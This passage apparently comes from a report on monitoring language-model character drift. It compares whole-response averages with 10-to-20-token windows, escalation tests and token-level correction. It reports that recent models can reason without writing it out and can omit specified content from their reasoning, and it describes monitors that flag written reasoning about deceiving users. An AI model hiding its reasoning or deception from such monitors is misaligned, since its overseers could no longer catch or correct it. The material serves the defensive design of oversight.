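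According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the figure was at most about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

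A character monitor still has good grounds to investigate when a model openly considers deceiving the user in its written reasoning. But the absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be that the character is unchanged, because the model can now do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Choosing a unit for each purpose

For slow drift, the evidence favours averaging over whole responses and comparing the result with other responses on the same topic. Characters differ clearly in these averages, and a delay of one response matters little when the change takes several turns. Scoring each token separately would add false alarms without detecting the drift sooner. An operator should still occasionally ask test questions in a copy of the conversation, since a response average can change with the user's tone while the model's values stay the same.

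A window of about 10 to 20 tokens is a reasonable starting point for finding a changed answer within a response. Windows of this size have succeeded in detecting harmful content, and the arithmetic for a 20-token excursion also supports them, but nobody has shown that they detect changes of character. The monitor should judge each response by its highest-scoring window, using a threshold set on complete harmless responses. Its designers should train it on labelled segments if they can get them.

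An alarm should then trigger the sick-parent test on copies cut before and after the excursion. With a dozen questions per copy and 100 tokens per answer, the test takes 2,400 tokens, six times the length of a 400-token response. If the monitor escalated 5.5% of responses, as Anthropic's probe does, the test would add an average of 132 tokens per response, about a third of its length. That may be acceptable for a developer testing a new model, but probably not for every user of a popular service.

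Correction during generation has to act on single tokens, because each new token becomes part of the context for the next. Activation capping does this without waiting for an alarm. A correction triggered by a moving average would start at least several tokens late, when the sour words were already in the text and the cache. The service could instead hold back the latest 20 tokens, then delete and regenerate them after an alarm, which would delay the text by 0.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Alfano and colleagues suggest using their alarms to trigger steering, but they don't report testing this. The system that Khatri describes can only stop a response, and Anthropic's system blocks the rest of it.
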